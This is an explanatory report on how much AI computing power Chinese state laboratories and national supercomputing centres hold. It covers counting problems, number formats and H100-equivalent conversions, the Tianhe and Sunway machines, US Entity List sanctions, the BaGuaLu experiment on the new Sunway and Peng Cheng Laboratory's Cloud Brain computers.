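# Chinese state laboratories and national supercomputing centres as holders of AI computing power

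## State holders of computing power and how their size is counted

Several parts of the Chinese state own or run computers large enough to train AI models. Some belong to research laboratories, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. Others are in national supercomputing centres, which are shared facilities for work like weather forecasting and engineering simulation. Since 2023 the science ministry has also backed the National Supercomputing Internet, a platform that links many of these sites and lets outside users book time on them. In 2026 the platform added a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Zhengzhou, Henan province.

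Large machines matter for AI because training takes so much computation. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Whether the Chinese state could train such models on its own hardware depends partly on how much it has. That is hard to tell from official announcements, because ownership overlaps and the same machine can have several advertised speeds, more than ten times apart.

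### The laboratories, the centres and the network

A state laboratory is a research institute that a central, provincial or city government founded and mainly funds. The central government gives national laboratories their mandate, while provincial laboratories get theirs from a province. Peng Cheng Laboratory began in 2018 as one of Guangdong's provincial laboratories, with Shenzhen's backing and the computer scientist Gao Wen as its first director. Zhejiang's provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 with Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba, so a state laboratory can have a private firm among its founders.

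The Ministry of Science and Technology approves national supercomputing centres, but other bodies build them. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*, the Guangdong and Guangzhou governments, Sun Yat-sen and the National University of Defense Technology jointly set up the Guangzhou centre with the ministry's support. In Zhengzhou, one university did most of the building. According to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021), the ministry approved that centre in April 2019 as the country's seventh and added it to the national list after an acceptance check.

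Supercomputers are mostly publicly funded because few users could afford one. 超算互联网联合体's *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), a white paper from the consortium behind the National Supercomputing Internet, gives the cost of a large supercomputer as more than $100 million. According to the white paper, governments worldwide usually pay for construction and then entrust a national laboratory, a university or a specialist body with running the machine. Chinese centres generally have to open their machines to outside users, and the consortium wants them to cover part of their costs by selling services. China had more than ten national centres by 2024, up from six in 2017, according to the white paper.

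The National Supercomputing Internet began as a proposal from the Jinan centre to the other centres in 2017. The ministry started the project in Tianjin on 17 April 2023, and 22 organisations formed the consortium. According to OpenGov Asia, the project aims to connect suppliers of computing with users and make supercomputers easier to use. The platform opened a year later, as Xinhua's *National Supercomputing Network Launched in Tianjin* (2024) reported. Its core node in Zhengzhou, the site of the 100,000-card cluster, officially began operating in July 2026. Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) lists the node's duties as operational management, scheduling, matching supply with demand, and industrial incubation.

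Wu (2026), in *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou*, puts the whole network at more than 3.5 million processor cores and 250,000 GPU cards. This hardware belongs to whoever connected it, not to a single body. SCNet's *HPC Service*, a page on the platform's own site, describes a "national integrated operation platform", and SCNet's *Becoming a supercomputing internet service provider* invites outside firms to join. Adding the network's total to the totals of its member centres would therefore count many chips twice.

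Double counting can happen with a single machine too, since one centre may carry several official titles. The national centre in Zhengzhou is also the Henan provincial supercomputing centre. In 2023 it received permission to prepare a third title: 高新时报 (2023), a local newspaper, reported that the ministry had approved nine "public AI computing platforms" and let sixteen more prepare, among them one called Songshan that relies on the Zhengzhou centre. Three announcements under three names could easily pass for three computers. (The 100,000-card core node really is a separate installation, although it stands in the same city.)

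The narrower count covers laboratories and ministry-approved centres, which have a research mission of their own. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are also state-owned, but they are telecom companies that sell cloud computing commercially, so their computing power needs to be counted separately. The same applies to city-owned AI computing centres, of which the consortium counted more than 40 cities building one by 2024. 孙 (2024) describes a typical case, again in Zhengzhou, where a third-tier subsidiary of the High-tech Zone's investment group finances and runs a centre that rents capacity to universities, firms and government offices. A count of all publicly owned computing power would include both groups and be much larger. Private firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are clearly outside the narrower count.

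### Owning, operating and using

A body's holding is the computing power that it owns or operates, whoever uses it. These roles often come apart.

A government's supercomputer can have a university as its day-to-day operator. The Zhengzhou centre's name includes those of the province and the nation, but Zhengzhou University does its buying. In December 2021 the university signed a contract for 1.465 million yuan of network-security services at the centre (郑州大学, 2021).

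Scheduling jobs on a computer is an even weaker claim to holding its computing power than operating it. Peng Cheng Laboratory runs a network called China Computing Net, which, according to 超算互联网联合体, linked more than 20 computing centres with a combined 3,000 petaflops (a petaflops is 10^15 operations a second). The laboratory's own Cloud Brain is the hub. The laboratory can send jobs to the other centres but does not hold their chips, so crediting it with all 3,000 petaflops would overstate what it has.

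The Shanghai Supercomputer Center's industrial platform ran more than 430,000 jobs in the ten years to 2020 for over a thousand companies, none of which needed to own a supercomputer. Most frontier AI developers also use chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI therefore credits rented computing power to the cloud company. Its "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China. Epoch AI warns that this does not mean the Chinese government owns them, so the category cannot be used to measure state holdings.

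### Why one machine has several speeds

An accelerator is a chip, usually mounted on a card, that specialises in multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Training a neural network consists mostly of this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known accelerator, and Huawei's Ascend 910 is the best-known Chinese one. An accelerator's speed depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number.

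FP64 stores a number in 64 bits, with about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. INT8 uses 8 bits, enough for the whole numbers from −128 to 127, which software scales to the range it needs. Pilz and colleagues compare the difference to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second.

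Simulation mostly needs high-precision numbers. A weather model computes each moment from the one before, so small rounding errors can build up over many thousands of steps. AI training can use less precise numbers because each step only moves the model's parameters in roughly the right direction. 师 and 郭 (2026) similarly explain to Henan readers in *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州* that forecasts and molecular simulations need many decimal places, while large models can work with rough values. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and now seem to be moving towards 8 bits.

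Nvidia's specification for the H100 gives a sense of the spread:

| Number format | Main use | Peak of one H100, in trillions of operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | simulation | 67 |
| FP16 | AI training | 989 |
| INT8 | running finished models, some training | 1,979 |

The 16-bit speed is about fifteen times the 64-bit speed, and the 8-bit speed is twice the 16-bit speed. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Training runs rarely benefit from this, and Pilz and colleagues leave such figures out.

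The ratio between formats varies from chip to chip, so a ranking by one format does not reliably predict a ranking by another. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score similarly on LINPACK, the 64-bit equation-solving test behind the Top500 list of supercomputers, at 560 and 440 petaflops. But Eagle is nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic, by the same researchers' figures, because Fugaku has no chips built for low precision. A national supercomputing centre can therefore rank high in the world and still be a poor place to train a language model. The newest Chinese designs are intended for both uses. According to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing*, the designers of the Zhengzhou cluster meant it to switch between high-precision science and low-precision AI within the same task.

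Chinese sources report computing power in different numerical formats. The consortium's white paper lists one network at 1,000 petaflops in double precision (FP64), another at 3,000 petaflops in half precision (FP16), and a third at 871 petaflops without stating the format. If all the chips had the H100's ratio of FP16 to FP64 performance, the first network would have about five times the computing power of the second, despite its smaller figure.

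### Converting to H100-equivalents

To compare machines with different chips, it helps to express each as a number of H100s. The simplest conversion divides the 16-bit peak of the whole machine, $P_{16}$, by the 16-bit peak of one H100:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{P_{16}}{989 \text{ teraflops}}$$

A hypothetical machine with a 16-bit peak of 1,000 petaflops, or "1000P" in Chinese sources, can perform 1,000,000 teraflops. Dividing by 989, the 16-bit peak of one H100 in teraflops, gives about 1,010 H100-equivalents. This divisor is about right for a real machine, since Pilz and colleagues give xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s, a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 teraflops a chip.

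Epoch AI instead divides a chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. It uses the 16-bit peak only if the chip lacks 8-bit arithmetic. For many machines, both rules give the same count. If the chips in the invented machine double their speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does, the machine reaches 2,000 petaflops. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 teraflops again gives about 1,010 H100 equivalents.

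If its chips cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the numerator drops back to 1,000 petaflops. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is the most literal reading of the rule, gives about 505. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 1,010. Epoch AI does not say which divisor it uses, so a twofold gap between its estimate and a simple 16-bit conversion may come from the choice of divisor alone.

H100-equivalents are a reasonable guide to capacity for training AI models but a poor guide to capacity for running finished ones. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for sale in China under US export controls, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but its fast memory lets it run finished models about as well on some workloads.

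### How long a training run takes

A machine's speed becomes more meaningful as a number of days. The time for a training run is

$$T = \frac{C}{P \times U}$$

where $T$ is the time in seconds, $C$ the total number of operations in the run, $P$ the machine's peak in operations per second, and $U$ the utilisation, meaning the share of the peak that the run actually achieves. $P$ has to be the peak in the format that the run uses.

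For a language model, a common approximation for the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. For models that activate only some of their parameters for any given token, $N$ should count only the active ones.

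Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24, operations. The hypothetical 1,000-petaflops machine performs 4 × 10^17 operations a second at 40% utilisation, so the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. At 20% utilisation it takes 69 days. If the advertised 1,000 petaflops is also an INT8 figure, for chips that run half as fast at 16 bits, a 16-bit run at 20% utilisation takes 139 days. Both uncertainties are fairly ordinary, and a press release would not normally resolve them.

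### Where peak figures mislead

The most basic problem is that an announced machine may not exist yet. In April 2025, 郑东发布's *又一“算力巨塔”落户郑东新区* (2025) announced "more than 5000P" at a site in eastern Zhengzhou, a joint project of a listed company and a state investor, where builders had only just started on the main structure. The High-tech Zone's centre was further along in June 2024, with 160 of a planned 200 petaflops in use, according to 孙. Pilz and colleagues exclude planned systems from their analysis for this reason, which removes 113 of the 825 entries they collected.

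Neither Zhengzhou announcement gives a number format. If the 5,000 petaflops are 16-bit, the finished site would equal about 5,060 H100s. If they are 8-bit, and the chips run 8-bit operations at the usual twice the 16-bit rate, it would equal half as many. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often also omit the type and number of chips, which would be the obvious way to check. Some announcements give a total for a whole zone or province. 师 and 郭 report that Henan has a target of 120 exaflops (120,000 petaflops) by the end of 2026, but this figure has no stated format and covers every owner in the province, so it is almost useless for estimating any one holder's computing power.

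Even an installed machine with a known format may train slowly, usually because of the network between its chips. In a large run the cards repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another, so a small delay or fault in any card can impair the whole system's performance, as 师 and 郭 explain in their article on the Zhengzhou core node. I would not treat a weak network as permanent, though, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that an owner can replace it for about 10–20% of the cost of the machine.

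Software also affects how much of its peak performance a machine reaches, because the chips need programs that keep them busy. Chinese accelerators have no programming system as mature as Nvidia's CUDA, so machines built from them may fall further short of their peak.

The National Supercomputing Internet's 250,000 cards do not form a single training machine, because distance between sites increases the time processors spend waiting for data. In a 2023 test that 超算互联网联合体 describes, a link between Beijing and Guangzhou carried 85 gigabits a second. A model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of 16-bit corrections at each training step, and sending them once over such a link would take about 19 seconds. Engineers can compress the data or exchange them less often, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses. But training across sites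 takes deliberate engineering and much better links than a booking platform needs.

Outsiders could once partly check the size of Chinese supercomputers against the Top500 list, to which owners submit measured LINPACK results. The United States sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing centres, and in 2022, according to Pilz and colleagues, China stopped submitting systems. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the country's 16-bit computing power. For many machines built since then, the owner's peak performance figure is the main evidence of size.

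## 2009 to 2022: supercomputing centres built for simulation

In the 2010s the owners of China's fastest computers submitted results to the TOP500, so the public record for that decade is fairly good. The record-setting machines stood in national supercomputing centres. The science ministry approved the first centre, in Tianjin, in May 2009. *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (Xinhua, July 2019) names five that followed, in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi. It leaves out the Zhengzhou centre, which did not have a machine yet. *Zhengzhou to Build China's Seventh Supercomputer Hub* (Dou, 2019) gives a planned peak of 100 petaflops and an expected completion date in the first half of 2020.

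Several levels of government shared the cost. The central government, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi paid for Wuxi's Sunway TaihuLight, according to DatacenterDynamics' *China's Sunway TaihuLight named world's most powerful computer*. It reportedly cost 1.8 billion yuan (about $270 million), including the building, research, hardware and software. Local governments had their own reasons to contribute. Dou reported that Henan wanted the Zhengzhou centre to help modernise industry in a largely agricultural region. The Tianjin centre's tenth anniversary was an occasion to praise the local chip, server and database industry that had grown up around it.

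### The Tianhe and Sunway machines

Most of the record-setting machines belong to two families, Tianhe and Sunway. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built the Tianhe computers. A state engineering centre for parallel computers built Sunway TaihuLight. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019) credits the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi with designing TaihuLight's main chips.

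Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, ranked first on the TOP500 in 2010. It combined 14,336 Intel Xeon processors with 7,168 Nvidia graphics chips, according to *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), a ranking of Chinese supercomputers. The Xeons have a combined rated speed of about 1.0 petaflops in FP64, and the Nvidia chips about 3.7. Graphics chips in a supercomputer were not yet a sign that it was intended for AI. Nvidia's chips of that generation ran 32-bit arithmetic at about twice their 64-bit speed and had no faster 16-bit mode.

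NUDT's next machine, Tianhe-2, led the list from June 2013. It ran on two kinds of Intel chip. Guangzhou Daily's *全球最快超级计算机落户广州* (2013) reported a peak of 54.9 petaflops and a sustained speed of 33.86 petaflops, both in double precision. The newspaper said the machine's 170 cabinets were due to move into the Guangzhou centre that October, and suggested gene sequencing and car development as uses.

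TaihuLight displaced it in June 2016 with 40,960 SW26010 chips, which were designed in China and have 260 cores each. Dongarra (2026) calculates the machine's peak speed in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. On each chip, 256 cores do most of the calculation, at 1.45 billion cycles a second and 8 operations a cycle, which gives about 2.97 teraflops. The four control cores raise this to 3.06 teraflops a chip, or 125.4 petaflops for the whole machine. On LINPACK it reached 93 petaflops, 74% of its peak, and drew 15.3 megawatts. TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine* listed its intended uses as climate and weather modelling, life science, advanced manufacturing and data analytics.

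| Machine | Centre | Year | Main chips | FP64 peak, petaflops | FP64 measured, petaflops | 16-bit peak, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | Tianjin | 2010 | Intel Xeon, Nvidia | 4.7 | 2.6 | – |
| Tianhe-2 | Guangzhou | 2013 | Intel | 54.9 | 33.9 | – |
| Sunway TaihuLight | Wuxi | 2016 | SW26010 | 125.4 | 93.0 | – |
| Tianhe-2A (upgrade of Tianhe-2) | Guangzhou | 2017–18 | Intel Xeon, Matrix-2000 | 100.7 | 61.4 | – |
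| New Sunway (OceanLight) | uncertain | 2021 | SW26010-Pro | over 1,000 | not submitted | 5,950 |
| New-generation Tianhe (Tianhe-3) | Tianjin | early 2020s | – | – | not submitted | – |

The last column is nearly empty because the TOP500 ranks machines only by 64-bit speed. Machines with similar names can also differ greatly in speed. The TOP500 lists a 2012 "Tianhe-1A Guangzhou Solution" at the Guangzhou centre with a peak of only 0.34 petaflops, less than a tenth of the Tianjin machine's.

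### Why simulation hardware gives little AI performance for its size

TaihuLight's FP64 peak equals that of about 1,900 H100s, at 67 teraflops each. For AI training, the whole machine would equal 127 H100s if its chips processed 16-bit numbers no faster than 64-bit ones, and about 500 even if they processed them four times as fast.

This is partly because a multiplier takes up chip area roughly in proportion to the square of the number of significant digits it handles. FP64 numbers have 53 significant binary digits and FP16 numbers have 11, so a 64-bit multiplier needs about (53/11)², or 23, times the area of a 16-bit one. AI chips use the area for thousands of small multipliers, arranged in grids that use each number many times after loading it, while simulation chips have fewer, wider multipliers. A wide multiplier can be split to process two or four short numbers at once, but this makes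 up for only part of the 23-fold difference.

Memory is another constraint. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the 16-bit value, two for its gradient, and twelve for 32-bit copies and running averages that keep the updates stable. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes, not counting the memory used to process text. TaihuLight has 32 gigabytes per processor, so even this fairly small model would have to be split across at least five processors. Those processors would spend time exchanging data that one large accelerator keeps in its own memory.

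Chip counts are also a poor guide to AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues credit Tianhe-2 with 48,000 accelerators in 2013. Summit, the US Department of Energy's machine at Oak Ridge, led their ranking at the start of 2019 with only 27,648, and Tianhe-2 was by then outside the top ten. Each of Summit's Nvidia V100s could reach about 125 teraflops at 16 bits because Nvidia had added dedicated matrix units to the chip.

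The US government bought Summit for research across many scientific disciplines, much as the Chinese centres bought their machines, so a scientific mission does not by itself make a computer weak at AI. The choice of chip matters more, and from 2015 US export controls increasingly restricted that choice for the Chinese centres.

### US export controls on the centres and their suppliers

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation anything that US export rules cover, including software and technology. The requirement also applies to transfers inside China, so a local distributor needs a licence to resell the goods to a listed centre. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority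 vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

The first action against the centres took effect on 18 February 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) listed NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Commerce Department said NUDT had used US processors and boards in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, supercomputers that "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It published no evidence for this. The licensing policy was fairly mild. The department would review applications involving the four Chinese bodies case by case, while under the same rule it would presume denial for seven names in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

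By June 2019 the department was concerned with the next generation of machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) describes NUDT, the Jiangnan Institute and the computer maker Sugon as the three bodies leading China's development of exascale machines, which reach 10^18 operations a second. The bureau added the Jiangnan Institute, Sugon and three chip companies linked to Sugon to the list. It cited Sugon's publicly acknowledged military customers and the Jiangnan Institute's ownership by a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff. It also reported that NUDT had kept buying goods under another name, from four addresses that were not on the list, so the 2015 controls had been only partly effective. The five new entries and NUDT's revised entry all carry a presumption of denial.

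The 2019 action also threatened one source of foreign chip designs. CGTN reported that Higon, one of the three chip companies, had formed two ventures with the US firm AMD. The bureau described one of the listed companies as a designer of x86 server chips, the type that Intel and AMD make.

In April 2021 the department added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, which put all seven official centres on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) also covers three chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The bureau said that all seven additions supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Because of that "and/or", the notice is weak evidence of what any particular centre did with its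 computers. The notice again set a presumption of denial, but it let shipments already on their way go ahead.

The controls removed Intel as a supplier for the Guangzhou centre's future purchases, but the centre kept the chips it already had. The 2015 listing was a blow to Intel, according to the Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*. NUDT responded with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, had a peak of 100.7 petaflops, nearly twice that of the original. But its main processors were still 2013-model Intel Xeons, and it reached 61% of its peak on LINPACK, compared with 74% for TaihuLight.

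TaihuLight is a weaker example of sanctions leading China to develop its own processors. It reached first place only 16 months after the 2015 listing, and a new processor normally takes several years to design and manufacture. China's effort to make its own supercomputer chips must therefore have begun earlier, though the controls probably strengthened it. The 2021 listings put pressure on chip design, because designers also depend on US software that falls under the same licence requirement.

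### The exascale machines outside the ranking

Chinese owners withdrew from the TOP500 in 2022, presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid US sanctions, according to Pilz and colleagues. The timing fits this inference. By then the Commerce Department had cited exascale development in describing the organisations it sanctioned, so listing a machine could have drawn attention to its suppliers. Another possible explanation is that a LINPACK run ties up a whole computer and its engineers. Companies often skip the TOP500 for this reason, but it explains less about centres that had submitted results for years.

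In 2026 the Shenzhen centre ran LINPACK on a new computer, LineShine, for submission to the TOP500, but the manufacturer and production process of its chip remained undisclosed, according to Dongarra. This secrecy is consistent with a wish to protect suppliers.

The ranking is now a poor guide to what the centres own. Guangzhou's Tianhe-2A fell from fourth place in 2019 to 31st in June 2025 as newer machines elsewhere joined the list. It was still the centre's only entry. But the centre also has a newer computer, Tianhe Xingyi, according to Lockwood (2026) in *National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou*. TaihuLight was still in the top 25 almost ten years after its debut, as Lafayette notes in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*.

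The new Sunway, or OceanLight, is the better documented of the unranked exascale machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate its 16-bit peak at 5.95 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents, from about 108,000 chips. In June 2021 it had the highest 16-bit peak in their dataset, 1.7 times that of Summit. On the public record, a Chinese scientific computer therefore had the highest AI peak in the world until Oak Ridge's Frontier overtook it in 2022, though company machines missing from the dataset could have been larger.

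The machine led because of its number of chips. The estimate implies about 55 teraflops per chip, less than half the figure for a V100 from 2017. The chip was still much better suited to AI than its predecessor. If the machine's FP64 peak is at least one exaflops, its 16-bit peak is at most about six times as high, while for an H100 the ratio is fifteen. This is consistent with a machine built for simulation whose designers had begun to provide for AI.

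It is less clear where the new Sunway is located and whether it is separate from TaihuLight. Lockwood, in *Sunway TaihuLight*, first treats it as an upgrade of TaihuLight, then notes that an upgrade would have required 2.6 times as many nodes and a new processor in each, so the two may be independent. The distinction hardly matters for AI capacity, because TaihuLight's 127 H100-equivalents would add about 2% to the new Sunway's total.

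The new Tianhe's AI capacity is harder to assess, because any figure would be a guess without a chip type or a 16-bit peak. According to Xinhua, the Tianjin centre was developing an exascale Tianhe-3 in 2019. TEDA's *National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin on a National List Once More* (2023) reported that the centre had installed its explicit dynamics software, a kind of program engineers use to simulate crashes and other impacts, on a "Tianhe new generation supercomputer". This is good evidence that the machine worked and that the centre used it for simulation.

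### BaGuaLu, a trillion-parameter test on the new Sunway

One experiment suggests that a Chinese supercomputer built for simulation could train very large AI models. On 5 April 2022, at the parallel programming conference PPoPP, Chinese researchers presented *BaGuaLu*, a system for training language models on the entire new Sunway. They described it as the first work to aim at "brain scale" models on a whole exascale supercomputer. The term compares the number of parameters in a model with the roughly 100 trillion synapses in the human brain.

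The test used 96,000 nodes, each with a 390-core processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*. That is about 37.4 million cores, consistent with the "over 37 million cores" in the paper's title.

The researchers chose a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every token uses all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, many layers consist of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only one or a few of them. Adding experts makes the model larger with little extra calculation per token. This suits a machine with many modest processors, because each can hold different experts. The processors keep copies of the shared layers and work through different batches of text at the same time.

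Using experts adds communication between processors. At every expert layer, tokens have to travel to the processors that hold their experts and back, so nearly every processor exchanges data with many others. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, their processors become overloaded while the rest wait. The researchers also had to write and tune the basic operations for Sunway's cores, since software for Nvidia chips does not run on them. They used mixed precision, with 16-bit arithmetic for most of the multiplication and 32-bit arithmetic for the steps sensitive to rounding errors.

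With this design the system trained a model of 14.5 trillion parameters at a little over one exaflops, and it could run training on a model of 174 trillion parameters. One exaflops is about 19% of the combined 16-bit peak of 96,000 such chips, at 55 teraflops each. That utilisation is respectable for a first attempt on an unusual processor, but well below the 40% in the earlier worked example.

On paper, the new Sunway was fast enough for the Chinese state to attempt a frontier training run in 2022. Google announced its language model PaLM in the same week. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. At one exaflops, the new Sunway would have finished the same amount of calculation in 29 days.

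### What the experiment leaves open

A high parameter count is weaker evidence of computing power than it seems. In 2021 another group of researchers pretrained a model with 10 trillion parameters in ten days on a fairly ordinary cluster of 512 GPUs. They first trained a version whose layers shared one set of parameters, then gave each layer its own copy and continued training. Even if every GPU had been as fast as an H100, the cluster's 16-bit peak would have been less than a tenth of the new Sunway's.

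The 174-trillion figure is mostly a measure of memory capacity. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model takes about 2.8 petabytes, more than twice all the memory in TaihuLight. Fitting it into a machine and running some training steps is an engineering achievement, but training it long enough to learn something would take far more computation. If training used just one token of text per parameter and every parameter were active, the run would need 1.8 × 10^29 operations, which would take nearly 5,800 years at one exaflops. If each token activated only one parameter in a thousand, it would still take almost six years. Recent language models are usually trained on many more than one token per parameter.

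Holding one exaflops for a month is also much harder than reaching it in a test. Even if each of the 96,000 nodes failed only once in five years, some node would fail about every 27 minutes. Engineers therefore save the state of the model regularly, so that a run can restart from the last save. For 14.5 trillion parameters, each save is about 230 terabytes and takes nearly four minutes at one terabyte a second. Saving less often would reduce these delays but mean repeating more work after each failure. The PaLM comparison also assumes that the new Sunway would train a model without experts as fast as it trained a mixture-of-experts model. A model without experts splits across processors differently and might run faster or slower.

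A competitive model also needs a large body of good text, a completed training run on that text, and scores on tests that other developers use. *BaGuaLu*'s headline results are a speed and two model sizes. Some press coverage went further than the researchers, who had claimed only that they could train a brain-scale model. Tom's Hardware wrote that scientists "have built" one, with possible uses from self-driving vehicles to scientific research.

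## 2018 to 2022: Cloud Brain I and II at Peng Cheng Laboratory

While the supercomputing centres were adapting simulation machines to AI, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen built computers specifically for AI. The second, Cloud Brain II, began trial operation in October 2020 with 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. Its 16-bit peak was less than a fifth of the new Sunway's, but researchers used it to train one of the largest Chinese language models of 2021 and part of another.

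### A Shenzhen laboratory with a national mandate

The laboratory opened in March 2018, after a series of talks in which Xi Jinping stressed the importance of technology to Guangdong and Shenzhen. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) also connects it with the development plan for the Greater Bay Area, which covers Hong Kong, Macau and nine nearby cities in Guangdong. The laboratory has since become a national laboratory, so its mandate now comes from the central government as well as the province. Gao Wen was still its director in May 2023 (GDToday, *Peng Cheng Laboratory unveiled Peng Cheng · Nebula System*, 2023). He also holds a post at Peking University, one of the universities that worked on the laboratory's models.

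Before laboratories like Peng Cheng existed, the Chinese government mostly paid for research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. A typical grant can support a research group but not a computer with thousands of chips. According to Ding and Xiao, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence combine money and staff from government, industry and universities, and they often fund or build AI models themselves.

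*The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a slide presentation by Gao with results up to June 2021, links Cloud Brain II to the state planning commission's major science facilities under the 14th Five-Year Plan. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported that the science ministry had separately approved the laboratory as one of its first open platforms for AI development. Gao also lists support for Shenzhen's AI applications as one of the machine's purposes.

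### From Nvidia to Huawei chips

Cloud Brain I dates from 2019 and ran on Nvidia chips. China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer* cites Gao for a speed of 120 petaflops, while Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*, which reads like a company release, gives 100. Neither article gives a number format. If these are 16-bit figures, the machine equalled about 100 to 120 H100s, or 800 to 960 V100s. The V100, at 125 teraflops, was Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2019.

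The laboratory and Huawei announced the first phase of Cloud Brain II later that year. By then the US Commerce Department had put Huawei on the Entity List, and three of the supercomputing centres had been on it since 2015. The laboratory therefore had good cause to worry about relying on US chips for a planned machine ten times larger, although neither partner gave that as the reason in the announcement.

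In September 2020 the project moved into a 3,011-square-metre site in the Shibilong Industrial Park, in Shenzhen's Nanshan District. The plan was to install four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters there, and tests were due to begin in October. Huawei advertised the smallest Atlas 900 at 256 petaflops in half precision (16-bit), so four of them would reach 1,024 petaflops. This is consistent with Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020), which reports 4,096 AI processors and a theoretical 16-bit speed of about one exaflops.

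Each chip can perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Gao. For the whole machine, that gives

$$4{,}096 \times 256 \text{ teraflops} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ teraflops} \approx 1.05 \text{ exaflops}$$

Dividing the total speed by the H100's 989 teraflops gives about 1,060 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 8-bit rule gives the same number because the Ascend 910, like the H100, doubles its speed at 8 bits. Unlike many Chinese announcements, this one includes a chip count, a speed per chip and a number format, and they are consistent with each other.

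| | Cloud Brain I | Cloud Brain II |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2019 | October 2020 (trial operation) |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, probably V100s | 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910s |
| Advertised speed, petaflops | 100 to 120 | 1,000 or more |
| H100-equivalents (calculated) | 101 to 121, if the format is 16-bit | 1,060 |

The new Sunway has about 26 times as many chips as Cloud Brain II, but only 5.7 times its 16-bit peak performance. The Ascend 910 trades performance at higher precision for speed at 16 bits. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of these chips in scientific computing, lists 2 teraflops for 32-bit work on the first version's vector units, which handle calculations other than matrix multiplication. Cloud Brain II's 4,096 chips would together reach about 8 petaflops on these units, while TaihuLight reaches 125 petaflops at 64 bits. Cloud Brain II would therefore have been poorly suited to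 most of a supercomputing centre's work.

### How the chips, servers and network fit together

The machine's 2,048 general-purpose processors are Huawei's Kunpeng chips. It has one Kunpeng for every two Ascends, the same ratio as Huawei's Atlas 800 training server. *Computational Performance and Energy Efficiency of ARM based HPC servers* (2024) describes one of these servers in a Frankfurt cluster, with four Kunpengs and eight Ascends. With the same number of chips per server, Cloud Brain II would have 512 servers, the number Gao gives for the network.

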